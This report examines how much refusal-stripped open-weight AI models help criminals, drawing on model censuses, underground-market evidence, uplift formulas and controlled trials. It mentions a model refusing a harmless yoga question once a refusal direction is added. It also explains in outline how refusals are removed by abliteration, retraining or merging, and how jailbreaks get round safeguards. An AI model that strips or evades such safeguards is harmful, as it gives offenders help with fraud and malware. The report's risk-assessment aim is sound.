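# Measuring how much refusal-stripped open AI models help criminals: evidence from underground markets, attack records and controlled trials

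## Open models, refusals and the criminal market

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Companies usually train the chat models they release this way to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy can undo that training. The result is a refusal-stripped model, which hobbyists and sellers tend to call "uncensored". It will usually write a phishing email (a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password, for example) where the original would have declined. People who argue over whether companies should release weights often assume that such models help criminals either a great deal or hardly at all. How much they help depends partly on what the stripping changes in a model and partly on how offenders worked before they had one.

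### What a download gives away

A language model's abilities are stored almost entirely in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful text. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore effectively has the model.

With a closed model, the developer keeps them. Users send requests to the company's servers, and the company can log each request, screen it with separate filters, ban the account behind it, or repair a fault for everybody at once. An open-weight release gives all of that up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, set out why developers might do it anyway. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so most of the world can only adapt what others have made. With the weights in hand, a small team can tune a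 model to a minority language, a clinic can keep patient records on its own machines, and outside researchers can look for flaws. (An open-weight model is not necessarily "open source". Developers often keep the training code and data to themselves, and some attach licence conditions, though a licence does nothing to stop a person who is already planning a fraud.)

A release is also permanent, because deleting a model from a hosting site does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues still count deletion by sites such as Hugging Face, a large public library of models, as a real barrier to casual misuse. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a 10a Labs survey of the supply of stripped models, describes one prolific account whose profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, though copies of the models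 stayed in circulation.

The developer also cannot see how a downloaded model is used, because a copy running on somebody's own computer sends nothing back. Developers of closed models draw on their own logs to report misuse, but nobody holds such logs for a downloaded model. A lack of reports of its use in crime is therefore weak evidence that criminals are not using it.

### How developers train refusals and how others remove them

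Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text, so it can continue almost any text, harmful or not. They then fine-tune it by training it further on selected examples. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Developers use this stage to make the model helpful and harmless, partly by teaching it to refuse some requests.

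A refusal is a learned response to a kind of request, and the knowledge behind the request can stay in the model's weights. Developers can target that knowledge instead by filtering dangerous material out of the training text. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist later tampering ten times as well as defences added after training. But filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, so it may suit parts of virology but seems a poor fit for fraud. Writing a scam email takes the same skill as writing any other persuasive letter, and a developer could hardly remove one ability while keeping the other.

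10a Labs distinguishes three ways of stripping refusals: editing the model's internal representations, retraining it, and merging it with another model.

The editing approach goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). As a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers suspect that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that a concept is more strongly present the further the point lies in its direction. Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found in each a single direction tied to refusal. The models largely stopped refusing a standard set of 100 harmful requests when this direction was erased, and they refused harmless requests when it was added. For example,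 one model declined to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Erasing the direction shows that refusals depend on it, and adding it shows that it is enough to produce them. The researchers then showed that they could make the same change permanent in the weights with little effect on the model's other abilities, and concluded that open chat models of the time were close to defenceless. Hobbyists call this kind of edit abliteration.

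The single-direction account of refusal now looks too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of requests that broke a safety policy, were beyond the model's abilities or were too vague. Each set had its own direction, though the safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest. Erasing one direction left other components of refusal in place, which suggests that stripping is a matter of degree. In a 2025 analysis by Sokhansanj that 10a Labs cites, uncensored models complied with only 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests.

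Retraining removes refusals by fine-tuning, the same general method that put them there. The model is fine-tuned on examples with the refusals taken out until it routinely complies. Merging combines the weights of an already stripped model with those of another, typically to gain an ability such as better reasoning. It need not involve new work on refusals, because the merged model can get its compliance from the stripped model.

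Removing a model's refusals does not teach it anything about crime, and some removal methods can make it less capable. Retraining it on criminal material could teach it something. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of online crime, notes that training on malware samples or fraud guides could improve a model's output, but it does not describe a case where this happened.

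A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. Unlike stripping out refusals, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can also work on closed models. It is less dependable because developers train their models against known jailbreaks, though attackers have so far kept finding new ones. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

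For an offender, a jailbroken closed model is usually more capable than a stripped open one. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. But a jailbreak may stop working at any time, and the provider may be keeping a record, whereas a stripped model is private and works consistently. Any estimate of what stripped models add to crime has to subtract what jailbreaks already offered, which is difficult because the sources don't clearly distinguish the two. Europol, for example, describes the malicious language models on the dark web as built or adapted to remove the constraints of legitimate commercial products, which could cover either a stripped open model or a jailbroken closed one with a new name. The same problem affects any malicious AI service, meaning a chatbot or tool sold to offenders, because it is hard to tell from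 the label which model it runs on.

### Fitting a model onto an ordinary computer

A downloaded model is only useful to someone who can run it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. The usual solution is quantisation, which rounds each parameter to a coarser value that takes fewer bits to store. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model needs about 35 gigabytes, and a model with 8 billion parameters shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Heavier rounding loses more precision.

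The people who strip models and the people who compress them are mostly different. 10a Labs found that compression specialists take stripped models from public pages and repackage them for home use, with no sign of explicit coordination. They do the same with models unrelated to refusal stripping. This repackaging does much to make stripped models accessible to people with little expertise. It also produces extra copies under other accounts, which is a large part of why takedowns achieve so little.

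### How cybercrime is organised

In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire, England, set up a fake version of a gift-voucher website and bought search adverts so that it appeared above the real one. He took it down after a week, having made £6,000. When police arrested him they found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer and 197 PayPal accounts that had received a total of £323,000. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, argue that the fraud was ordinary, although the police called it sophisticated. They consider it fairly trivial to imitate a website and point out that businesses buy adverts too. To them, the case was unusual only because the police solved it.

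Collier and Clayton argue that the language is inflated because nearly everyone benefits from it. A company looks less careless if the criminals who robbed it are described as clever, police have an excuse for the cases they cannot solve, and security firms have products to sell. They wrote this in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, but the incentives remain, and some of the same parties now publish accounts of criminal AI use.

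*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the 1980s and early 1990s as a period when small numbers of fairly skilled people committed online crime with tools they built themselves. A market in tools developed later, but the tools were hard to use and buyers needed help. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to bundle the tool and the help into a service, which is known as cybercrime-as-a-service. As a result, according to *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, offenders can pay someone else to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) or send spam instead of doing it themselves.

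Collier and Clayton describe the roles in the trade that has grown out of this. A tiny number of people discover new kinds of attack, and most of them work for universities, security companies or states. Criminals make little use of many of these discoveries, such as Rowhammer, a well-known attack on computer memory. Skilled intruders work through lists of flaws that others have found. Tool builders package known flaws and tricks for sale and seldom write the code from scratch. The phishing kits they sell had barely changed in 15 years. Collier and Clayton attribute the vast majority of direct, serious harm to the more capable buyers, whom they call entrepreneurs. These buyers don't need to understand the tools they use. Beginners, or "script kiddies", can just about follow a guide or operate a service.

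Recent cases show how criminals get tools and services from other criminals. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data and demands payment, and Europol describes ransomware programmes that almost anyone can join. The operators supply the malicious software, a site for publishing stolen data and help with negotiating, and the affiliate carries out the attack. Qilin, a dominant group in 2025, lets its affiliates keep 80 to 85 per cent of the ransom. Other criminals sell ready-made access to company networks. In October 2025 police arrested a Latvian group of seven that rented out phone numbers from about 40,000 SIM cards. Customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts.

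Criminal services can attract large numbers of buyers. In April 2026, police in 21 countries acted against services that charge a fee to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. According to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026), they sent warnings to more than 75,000 users, took down 53 domains and made four arrests. Domains and arrests don't reliably show how many sellers there are, so the exact ratio is unknown, but the market clearly has far more customers than suppliers.

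Lack of technical skill is often not what holds back would-be offenders who can already rent the technically difficult parts of a cybercrime. For them, an AI model that explains how to write malicious code competes with a finished product that comes with customer support. Collier and Clayton say technical skill rarely decides who succeeds. Hughes and colleagues point instead to organisation: finding and managing customers, keeping servers up, and turning stolen data into money, all while police and platforms try to stop them.

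Skill still matters somewhat. Collier and Clayton observe that entrepreneurs move into a type of crime as better tools reduce the skill it requires, so a tool that reduced it further could draw more people in. They also note that few service operators can automate their own dull tasks, and that those who can gain a huge advantage. A language model might well help with that automation. But much of this work is translation, bookkeeping, customer messages and simple scripts, which an ordinary model will do if the user does not mention the crime. In those cases, removing refusals gives the offender no additional help.

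Europol is more concerned, concluding in its 2026 assessment that accessible AI tools lower the barrier to entry and let criminals run larger operations with less direct involvement. This need not contradict the criminologists, who would mostly ask how much of a barrier was left for AI to lower. But they described the older market, so their account doesn't show what AI has changed since, and Europol's judgement covers AI tools generally rather than stripped models specifically.

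The question is how much a refusal-stripped model changes what an offender can do, compared with using a jailbroken chatbot, buying a kit or hiring a specialist. Counts of models and downloads are evidence of supply, and laboratory tests are evidence of what the models could do. Adverts, forum posts and records of offences give a patchy view of what offenders buy, say and do. Controlled trials, which give a tool to some people and withhold it from others, come closest to measuring the difference it makes, but the participants are seldom criminals.

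## What criminal uplift means and how it could be measured

Uplift is the change in what a person achieves because they have a particular tool. Suppose a fraudster takes money from ten people using a refusal-stripped model, and would have taken it from eight using emails he wrote himself. The model's uplift is two victims, although a news report would probably mention all ten.

Researchers cannot observe the same fraudster over the same month both with and without a model, so they have to estimate how the fraudster would have done without it, usually from other people who did not have the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect", because "uplift" implies that people do better with AI. They may do no better, or they may do worse, as when a beginner wastes a week on generated malware that never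 runs. Organisations also use "uplift" differently. According to the same guidelines, the research institute RAND has used it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help to people planning harm, and OpenAI for changes from one version of a model to the next.

### Compared with what?

Marginal uplift is the change compared with the best alternative the person would otherwise have used. If a fraudster defrauds ten people with a stripped model but could have defrauded nine with a jailbroken closed model, the stripped model's marginal uplift is one victim. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to society as a whole, defining the marginal risk of open models as the risk they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search.

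The best alternative depends on the offender and the job. A jailbroken closed model is more capable than a refusal-stripped open model, but less reliable and private. A stolen or resold account hides the user's identity, but the model still refuses harmful requests. A ready-made script needs no prompting. A hired specialist will often do better than any chatbot but has to be paid, while a web search is free but slow. Comparing these alternatives therefore means considering price, effort and the risk of arrest as well as the chance of success.

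AI companies have not settled on a comparison either. Several publish thresholds at which a model's abilities call for extra safeguards, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared their wording for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI as its baseline, while OpenAI named no baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another framework that counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools" but does not define how much help is enough. The choice of baseline matters because a new model could easily give criminals much more help than they would have without generative AI, but almost no more than last year's chatbots gave them.

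An estimate of marginal uplift also has to specify whether it covers one more model or all open-weight models. Suppose the fraudster's second choice is a paid criminal chatbot that itself runs on a stripped open model. The marginal uplift from his own download is then small, but the marginal uplift from open-weight models as a whole may still be large, because the paid chatbot would not exist without them.

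### From one offender to total harm

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes the point that a definition of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk. For crime, the usual model is a multiplication. Anterola and colleagues take the number of attempts at some kind of attack, multiply it by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does, and count AI's contribution as the difference between that product with AI and without it. Separating the offenders who take up a tool from those who do not gives a slightly longer formula:

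> extra harm = (existing attempts × share adopting × change in success rate × loss per success) + (new attempts × success rate × loss per success)

The terms mean the following.

- **Existing attempts** are those that offenders would make over some period, such as a year, whether or not the tool existed.
- **Share adopting** is the fraction of those attempts in which offenders use the tool. Someone who downloaded a model and tried it once barely affects it.
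- **Change in success rate** is the rate with the tool minus the rate without it. Subtracting the rate with no AI gives uplift, and subtracting the rate with the best alternative gives marginal uplift.
- **New attempts** are those that nobody would make without the tool. They may come from newcomers or from old hands with more time.
- **Success rate**, in the second half, is the whole rate with the tool, because these attempts would otherwise not have happened.
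- **Loss per success** is the average harm to the victim, usually in money.

The formula subtracts total harm without the tool from total harm with it. Without the tool, total harm is the number of existing attempts times the old success rate times the loss per success. People who ignore the tool cause the same harm either way, so their harm cancels out. The difference is the extra harm from adopters' improved results plus all the harm from new attempts.

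In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack in a similar way. They separate the number of offenders from the number of attempts each one makes, so they can distinguish an increase in offenders from an increase in attempts per offender. But their models have no term for adoption. They define marginal risk as the risk added when every offender in a scenario makes full use of AI, and they assume that refusals do not hinder offenders. Where AI helps, their results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of current harm.

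The formula leaves a good deal out:

- It uses one figure for loss per success. An offender may use a better tool to go after richer or better-defended victims, which Murray and colleagues call target uplift. The loss then changes too, and the calculation needs the new success rate times the new loss, minus the old rate times the old loss.
- It treats adopters as typical. If the most able offenders take up AI first, a comparison between them and everyone else will credit the tool with their skill.
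- It treats attempts as independent. In practice a flood of scam messages may reach the same people, who become harder to fool, so later attempts succeed less often.
- It ignores crimes that an offender gives up. If a burglar takes up phishing, the extra harm is the phishing minus the burglaries.

It also measures harm to victims, not benefit to the offender. A fraudster who commits the same frauds in half the time is better off, but his victims lose no more than before. The saved time affects this measure only if he uses it for more attempts, which are counted as new ones.

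### An example with invented numbers

Suppose offenders attempt a type of fraud 10,000 times a year. Two per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1,000, so the yearly harm is $200,000. Offenders then start using a stripped model in 5 per cent of attempts, and the success rate in those attempts rises to 3 per cent. Those 500 attempts now produce 15 successes instead of 10, which costs victims an extra $5,000 a year.

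Now suppose those offenders could have succeeded in 2.8 per cent of attempts with a jailbroken closed model. They would have succeeded 14 times anyway, so the stripped model adds one victim and $1,000. The other $4,000 was still uplift, but a ban on stripped models would not have prevented it.

Adding 200 new attempts at the 3 per cent rate produces six more successful frauds, at a cost of $6,000. These attempts increase the volume of fraud by only 2 per cent, but they do more harm than a tool that made its existing users 50 per cent more successful. New offenders and extra attempts can therefore matter more than improved skill, because each new attempt adds a full 3 per cent chance of success, while an existing attempt adds only the difference between 3 per cent and the offender's success rate without the tool.

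The $6,000 figure assumes that none of the 200 attempts would have happened without the refusal-stripped model. If the jailbroken model alone would have drawn half of these people into fraud, their 100 attempts belong with the existing ones and add only 0.2 percentage points each, or $200 in total. The other 100 still add $3,000, which brings the figure to $3,200. If all 200 attempts would have happened anyway, the figure falls to $400.

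Adoption has just as strong an effect. If offenders had used the model in every attempt, as Murray and colleagues assume for AI in general, the first figure would have been $100,000 instead of $5,000.

### Different offenders, different crimes

Measuring uplift for all criminals together can miss a large effect in one group, because the overall average can still be close to zero.

Novices have the most room to improve and are the most likely source of new attempts, but they are less able to notice when a model is wrong, and many can rent a finished service instead. Skilled offenders can spot and correct the mistakes, but stripping a model's refusals gives them almost no marginal uplift on tasks where an unmodified chatbot would do. Organised groups can hire people with the skills they lack, so they are more likely to gain by saving on wages and having each worker handle more victims, which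 would appear in the formula as new attempts.

The crimes differ as much as the people. Fraud typically involves many attempts with a low success rate, so small changes in volume or persuasiveness add up. Breaking into a company's network takes a series of steps, and the attack fails if any necessary step fails. Anterola and colleagues and Murray and colleagues both multiply the chances of each step succeeding, given that the earlier ones worked. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an intruder has a 40 per cent chance of getting in, a 50 per cent chance of spreading through the network and a 10 per cent chance of getting paid. The overall chance is 2 per cent. A model that raises the first figure to 60 per cent raises the overall chance to 3 per cent, but it doesn't help someone who has no way to collect the money. Improving a step that already works nine times in ten also gains little,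 since perfecting it would raise the overall chance by only a ninth.

Abusive imagery, such as fake sexual pictures of a real person, fits the formula least well. The harm begins when someone makes or shares the picture, and counting victims would measure it better than dollar losses. Refusals probably matter more here than in fraud, because a request to undress a person in a photograph is hard to disguise as office work. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for such pictures to gauge how well safeguards work, since few people would pay if anyone could make them with a free tool. Competition and computing costs also affect the price, so a fall would not prove that safeguards had failed.

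### What each kind of evidence can measure

No source of evidence covers the whole formula.

| Evidence | Where it bears on the formula | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of models and downloads | Limits on who could adopt | Who downloaded them, and whether they committed a crime |
| Prices of criminal AI services | Cost of entry, and so new attempts | How many people bought, and what they did next |
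| Forum posts | Adoption and entry among people who post | Whether the crimes took place |
| Attack records | Existing attempts, loss per success, some adoption | Failed attempts, and usually which model |
| Laboratory tests of models | What success rate might be possible | What a real offender would achieve |
| Controlled trials | Change in success rate | Adoption, new attempts and losses |

The result of a controlled trial depends on what the comparison group had. RAND's trial of AI help with hacking, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of its participants no AI, so it measured uplift over no AI. Measuring the marginal uplift of a stripped model would require a comparison group with a jailbroken closed model, and ideally another with ready-made tools. *Principles and Guidelines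 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns of contamination, where people in the comparison group use AI anyway. If it helps them, the trial understates the effect. As models do more of the work themselves, measuring how well they perform alone also becomes useful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish results for the person alone, the AI alone and both together.

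The number of new attempts, which had such a large effect in the invented example, is the hardest term to observe. A trial recruits its participants, so it cannot show how many people would have turned to crime unprompted. Attack records mix new attempts with old ones. Researchers can compare the number of attacks before and after a model's release, but other models, new scams and changes in policing in the same months can also affect that number.

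Experts have filled some of the gaps with judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom agreed to estimate the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of success, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Across the nine scenarios, no single factor consistently drove the uplift. This is a weak reason not to measure uplift by success rates alone, because so much of the evidence is simulated opinion.

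Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier to represent how open release changes the harm from a model. They set the harm from a model available through a public service at 1 and allow a higher value for open weights, because users can copy the model, strip out its refusals and build it into other tools. They chose the values themselves, for illustration, and acknowledge that their evidence is weakest on how the form of release changes the harm. A single multiplier also combines adoption, success and entry, so two people could agree on the number while disagreeing about all three.

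### How the evidence misleads

Many claims about AI crime lack a denominator. A security company that finds 1,000 phishing emails written with AI has learned little about adoption unless it knows how many emails it checked and how it chose them. Success rates have the same problem. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers reveal little, and what they do reveal is mostly about attacks that worked, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

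Loss figures are incomplete too. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with losses of $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. The average loss was about $19,300 per complaint, but this may overstate the loss per successful crime, because people who lose $50 may not bother to complain. In *What a fool I was*, Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026) compare a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

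Surveys of victims avoid part of this problem because they also reach people who never went to the police. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses such surveys and figures for security spending to estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI's summary of the same work, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, attributes about $100 billion of the central estimate to defence spending, which is not a loss to a victim of any particular attack. A 1 per cent rise due to AI would add $5 billion to the central estimate, too little to detect within such a wide interval. Yearly totals therefore cannot show whether stripped models have done little harm or a lot.

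Survivorship bias can also make a method look more successful than it is, because people who make money from it may write a guide while those who fail drift away. Police records are biased the other way if careless offenders are easier to catch, since an investigator who knows only the offenders in custody may underestimate what others can do with the same tool.

The people supplying the evidence also have interests that can bias it. Security companies and sellers of criminal chatbots have reason to exaggerate how much AI helps criminals. A fraudster with a profitable method has reason to say nothing, because publicity attracts competitors and police. These biases work in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large they are, so they may not cancel out.

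Stripped models are hard to trace, especially when they run on the offender's own computer. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between running a model on one's own machine, on rented general-purpose computers and on a service that specialises in hosting models. A specialist host knows which models it runs and could help a developer to monitor them, but a personal computer involves no such third party. Victims have few clues to offer, because a well-written scam email carries no reliable mark of the model that produced it. Investigators may need to seize the offender's computer to learn which model was used, and evidence collected any other way will tend to overstate the share of closed models.

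Finding no evidence of harm is still informative when real harm would probably have left some. Hughes and colleagues make this argument about forums. They accept that successful users may keep quiet, but they say that AI is a fashionable subject, that sellers could use it to promote their products, and that anyone who could demonstrate a repeatable method would gain standing. If AI were giving people new criminal skills on a large scale, they would expect to see much more sign of it.

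The strength of the argument depends on how likely the signs would be in each case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a search would have an 80 per cent chance of finding convincing guides on forums if stripped models greatly helped novices, and a 20 per cent chance if they did not. Finding none is then four times as likely if the models help little, so it is some evidence that they help little. Organised groups have less reason to discuss their methods in front of strangers, so for them the chances might be 5 per cent and 1 per cent. A search that finds nothing is then 95 per cent likely if the models help a great deal and 99 per cent likely if they do not, so it is hardly evidence at all.

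## How many refusal-stripped models exist and who uses them

Researchers can count the stripped models that people publish, but nobody can observe what people do with them on their own computers. Three censuses of Hugging Face, the model library, produced totals of 3,471, 8,608 and 11,598. The totals differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

Testing every model for refusals would take too long. Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that each one takes at least ten minutes to install, which adds up to at least 13 years. All three censuses therefore rely mostly on what uploaders write about their models.

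### Three ways of counting

The simplest way to count refusal-stripped models is to search for words that uploaders use to describe them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched names, tags and descriptions for "uncensored" and similar terms, excluded image generators and other kinds of model, and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. A repository is a page holding the files for a model, or sometimes for several versions of it. This method misses stripped models whose uploaders use other words, and it includes some models that nobody has stripped. For example, Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", but a model tuned to play characters may still refuse a request for malware.

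10a Labs searched for more words, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. Among them, GPT-5, an OpenAI model, identified 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 sets of malicious training data, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It rejected the other 30 per cent as false hits, which suggests that a word search alone overcounts by a wide margin. But GPT-5 classified each candidate only once and nobody checked a sample of its decisions, so its error rate is unknown.

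Lin and colleagues looked for stripped models, including those whose uploaders don't mention refusals. They gathered 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets and traced which came from which. They then labelled about 2,600 examples and trained a neural network to label the rest using their descriptions and related models and datasets. These relationships help because, for example, an uncensored model fine-tuned on a collection of toxic answers is probably still uncensored. The network classified 11,598 models as uncensored.

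On the models that the researchers had labelled, the network was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for word matching. But this test was fairly easy, because the uncensored examples came from a directory of such models or carried the tag "uncensored", and the others came from official organisations that described their safety training. The network is mainly needed for models with vague or missing descriptions, and the test gives little evidence of how well it classifies those. In one known mistake, it labelled a small Meta model as uncensored because the description warned about risky output.

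The definition is a bigger problem than the network's mistakes. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, which includes base models. These have been through only the first stage of training and never learned to refuse, so they are not refusal-stripped.

### Originals and copies

Most of the repositories hold repackaged versions of other models. Lin and colleagues classed 8,647 of their 11,598 repositories as compressed copies. That leaves about 2,950, not far from the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found. Sokhansanj's total includes at least 4,609 repositories in a format meant for home computers, which leaves at most 4,000 others. People had probably published a few thousand distinct stripped models by early 2026, but the counts differ too much in date and definition to give a precise figure.

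| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Method | Network trained on descriptions and family links | Word search | Word search, then sorting by GPT-5 |
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360, including 178 data sets |
| Repackaged copies | 8,647 | At least 4,609 | 8,164 |
| Main weakness | Includes base models | Includes role-play models that may still refuse | Nobody checked the sorting |

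*Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had 2,669,509 public model repositories in February 2026, so stripped models made up less than half of 1 per cent, even counting copies. The censuses leave out models that people strip and keep private. They also focus on Hugging Face, although Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other sites.

At least 1,055 accounts have published original stripped models, and 61 per cent of them published only one. But just three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies.

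### How often the models comply

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Sokhansanj also judged a sample of 300 answers, and agreed with GPT-5 in 99.7 per cent of cases about whether the model had complied. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of requests on average, and the ordinary ones with 19.2 per cent. The 74.1 per cent that 10a Labs quotes comes from an earlier version of the paper.

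Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models, so the 20 were not a random sample. "Unsafe" also covered more than crime. One request, a test of Chinese rules, was for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwanese sovereignty. But compliance with plainly harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, rose from almost nothing to more than 75 per cent.

Lin and colleagues tried 55 harmful requests on 106 models. The 84 uncensored models answered 69 per cent of the requests, compared with 23 per cent for the other 22 models. The gap was wider for malware (89 per cent against 30) and fraud (79 against 25) than for sexual content (40 against 15). The study counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so some answers may be useless, though GPT-4o also rated the uncensored models' replies as much more harmful than the others'.

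Both tests confirm that stripped models usually comply. They also show that ordinary open models already answer about a fifth of such requests without a jailbreak, and stripping adds nothing for those requests.

### Faster production, mostly of small models

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took a working knowledge of its internals. Then a free tool made it possible with a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool came out and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

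The tool may not explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026, and the rest, about 150 a month, still well exceeded the old monthly total. Some of the rest may also have been made with it, since 21 per cent of all originals carry no sign of how their makers stripped them.

Journalists' counts also point to growth. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, reported more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that by July the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Both counts depend on labels and probably include many copies.

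An offender needs only one model that works, so once a few hundred exist, thousands more add little unless they are better. Newer ones often are, because people strip open-weight models as companies release them. Sokhansanj found that surges in uploads tended to follow major releases. Chinese models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, rose from 1 per cent of new uncensored models in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this rise to their availability, not to a preference for Chinese models. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker found stripped versions of several leading open models, including some that their uploaders advertised for hacking.

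Most stripped models are still small. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion. A good gaming computer can run a model of that size even without compression.

### Why downloads do not reveal offenders

The average model in the census by Lin and colleagues had 15,461 downloads, which implies a total of about 179 million. The most popular, with almost 20 million, was a base model from the French company Mistral. Four others in the top ten were also base models, and the five together had about 50 million downloads. Two more were chat models that Mistral itself released. Developers use models like these in many ordinary products, so the totals are a very poor measure of demand for stripped models, let alone of crime.

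Sokhansanj's total of 43.1 million downloads is more relevant, although it includes the role-play models. It is only slightly higher than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model.

Hugging Face publishes download counts but not the number of people who download. One person may download the same model every day onto a newly rented computer, while a website owner can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it. The counts exclude downloads from other libraries, and Hugging Face gave no figure for about a tenth of the repositories in Sokhansanj's census. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models in general, describes the site's historical download data as prone to large variations and unexplained features.

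The breakdown of downloads also has problems. Sokhansanj reports that compressed versions make up 47.5 per cent of repositories but only 10.1 per cent of downloads, and concludes that people mostly want the full-quality files. But the account with the most repositories has more than a fifth of all downloads, and 10a Labs identifies it as the largest maker of compressed copies. Sokhansanj counted repositories without a compression label as uncompressed, which may explain the contradiction.

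To estimate the number of offenders from downloads, a researcher would need to know how many downloads each person makes and what share of those people commit crimes with the model. If the average user makes 10 downloads and one user in 1,000 is an offender, 43.1 million downloads represent about 4,300 offenders. If the average user makes 100 downloads and one in 100,000 is an offender, they represent about four, and the download data give no reason to prefer either guess.

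### What people do with them

Uploaders' descriptions suggest much more interest in sex and fiction than in hacking. Lin and colleagues found erotic or other adult role-play in the descriptions of 3,446 models, about 30 per cent of their total, and offensive cybersecurity in 413, under 4 per cent. Much of the role-play is private entertainment, but some is abusive. One erotic role-play service has reportedly carried scenarios involving child sexual abuse, and some users kept looking for ways around its rules against such scenarios.

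Other people object to refusals in principle, or want to keep their work private. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) sorted remarks from a Reddit forum for people who run open models. Of 34 remarks about censorship, 26 opposed it, and one user argued that uncensored models reason better. Another 28 remarks concerned independence, including reluctance to send code and documents to an American company. The remarks came from enthusiasts who chose to post, and they may not be typical of everyone who downloads a stripped model.

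Some professional work also involves requests that an ordinary model might refuse. Security testers attack systems with the owner's permission, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that automated the removal of refusals, told NPR that AI models are tools, so some people will use them for crime. He also objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable.

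The same NPR report, carried by WYSU, describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended Weidmann's tool to somebody planning scam calls. Neither anecdote shows that an attack or fraud followed.

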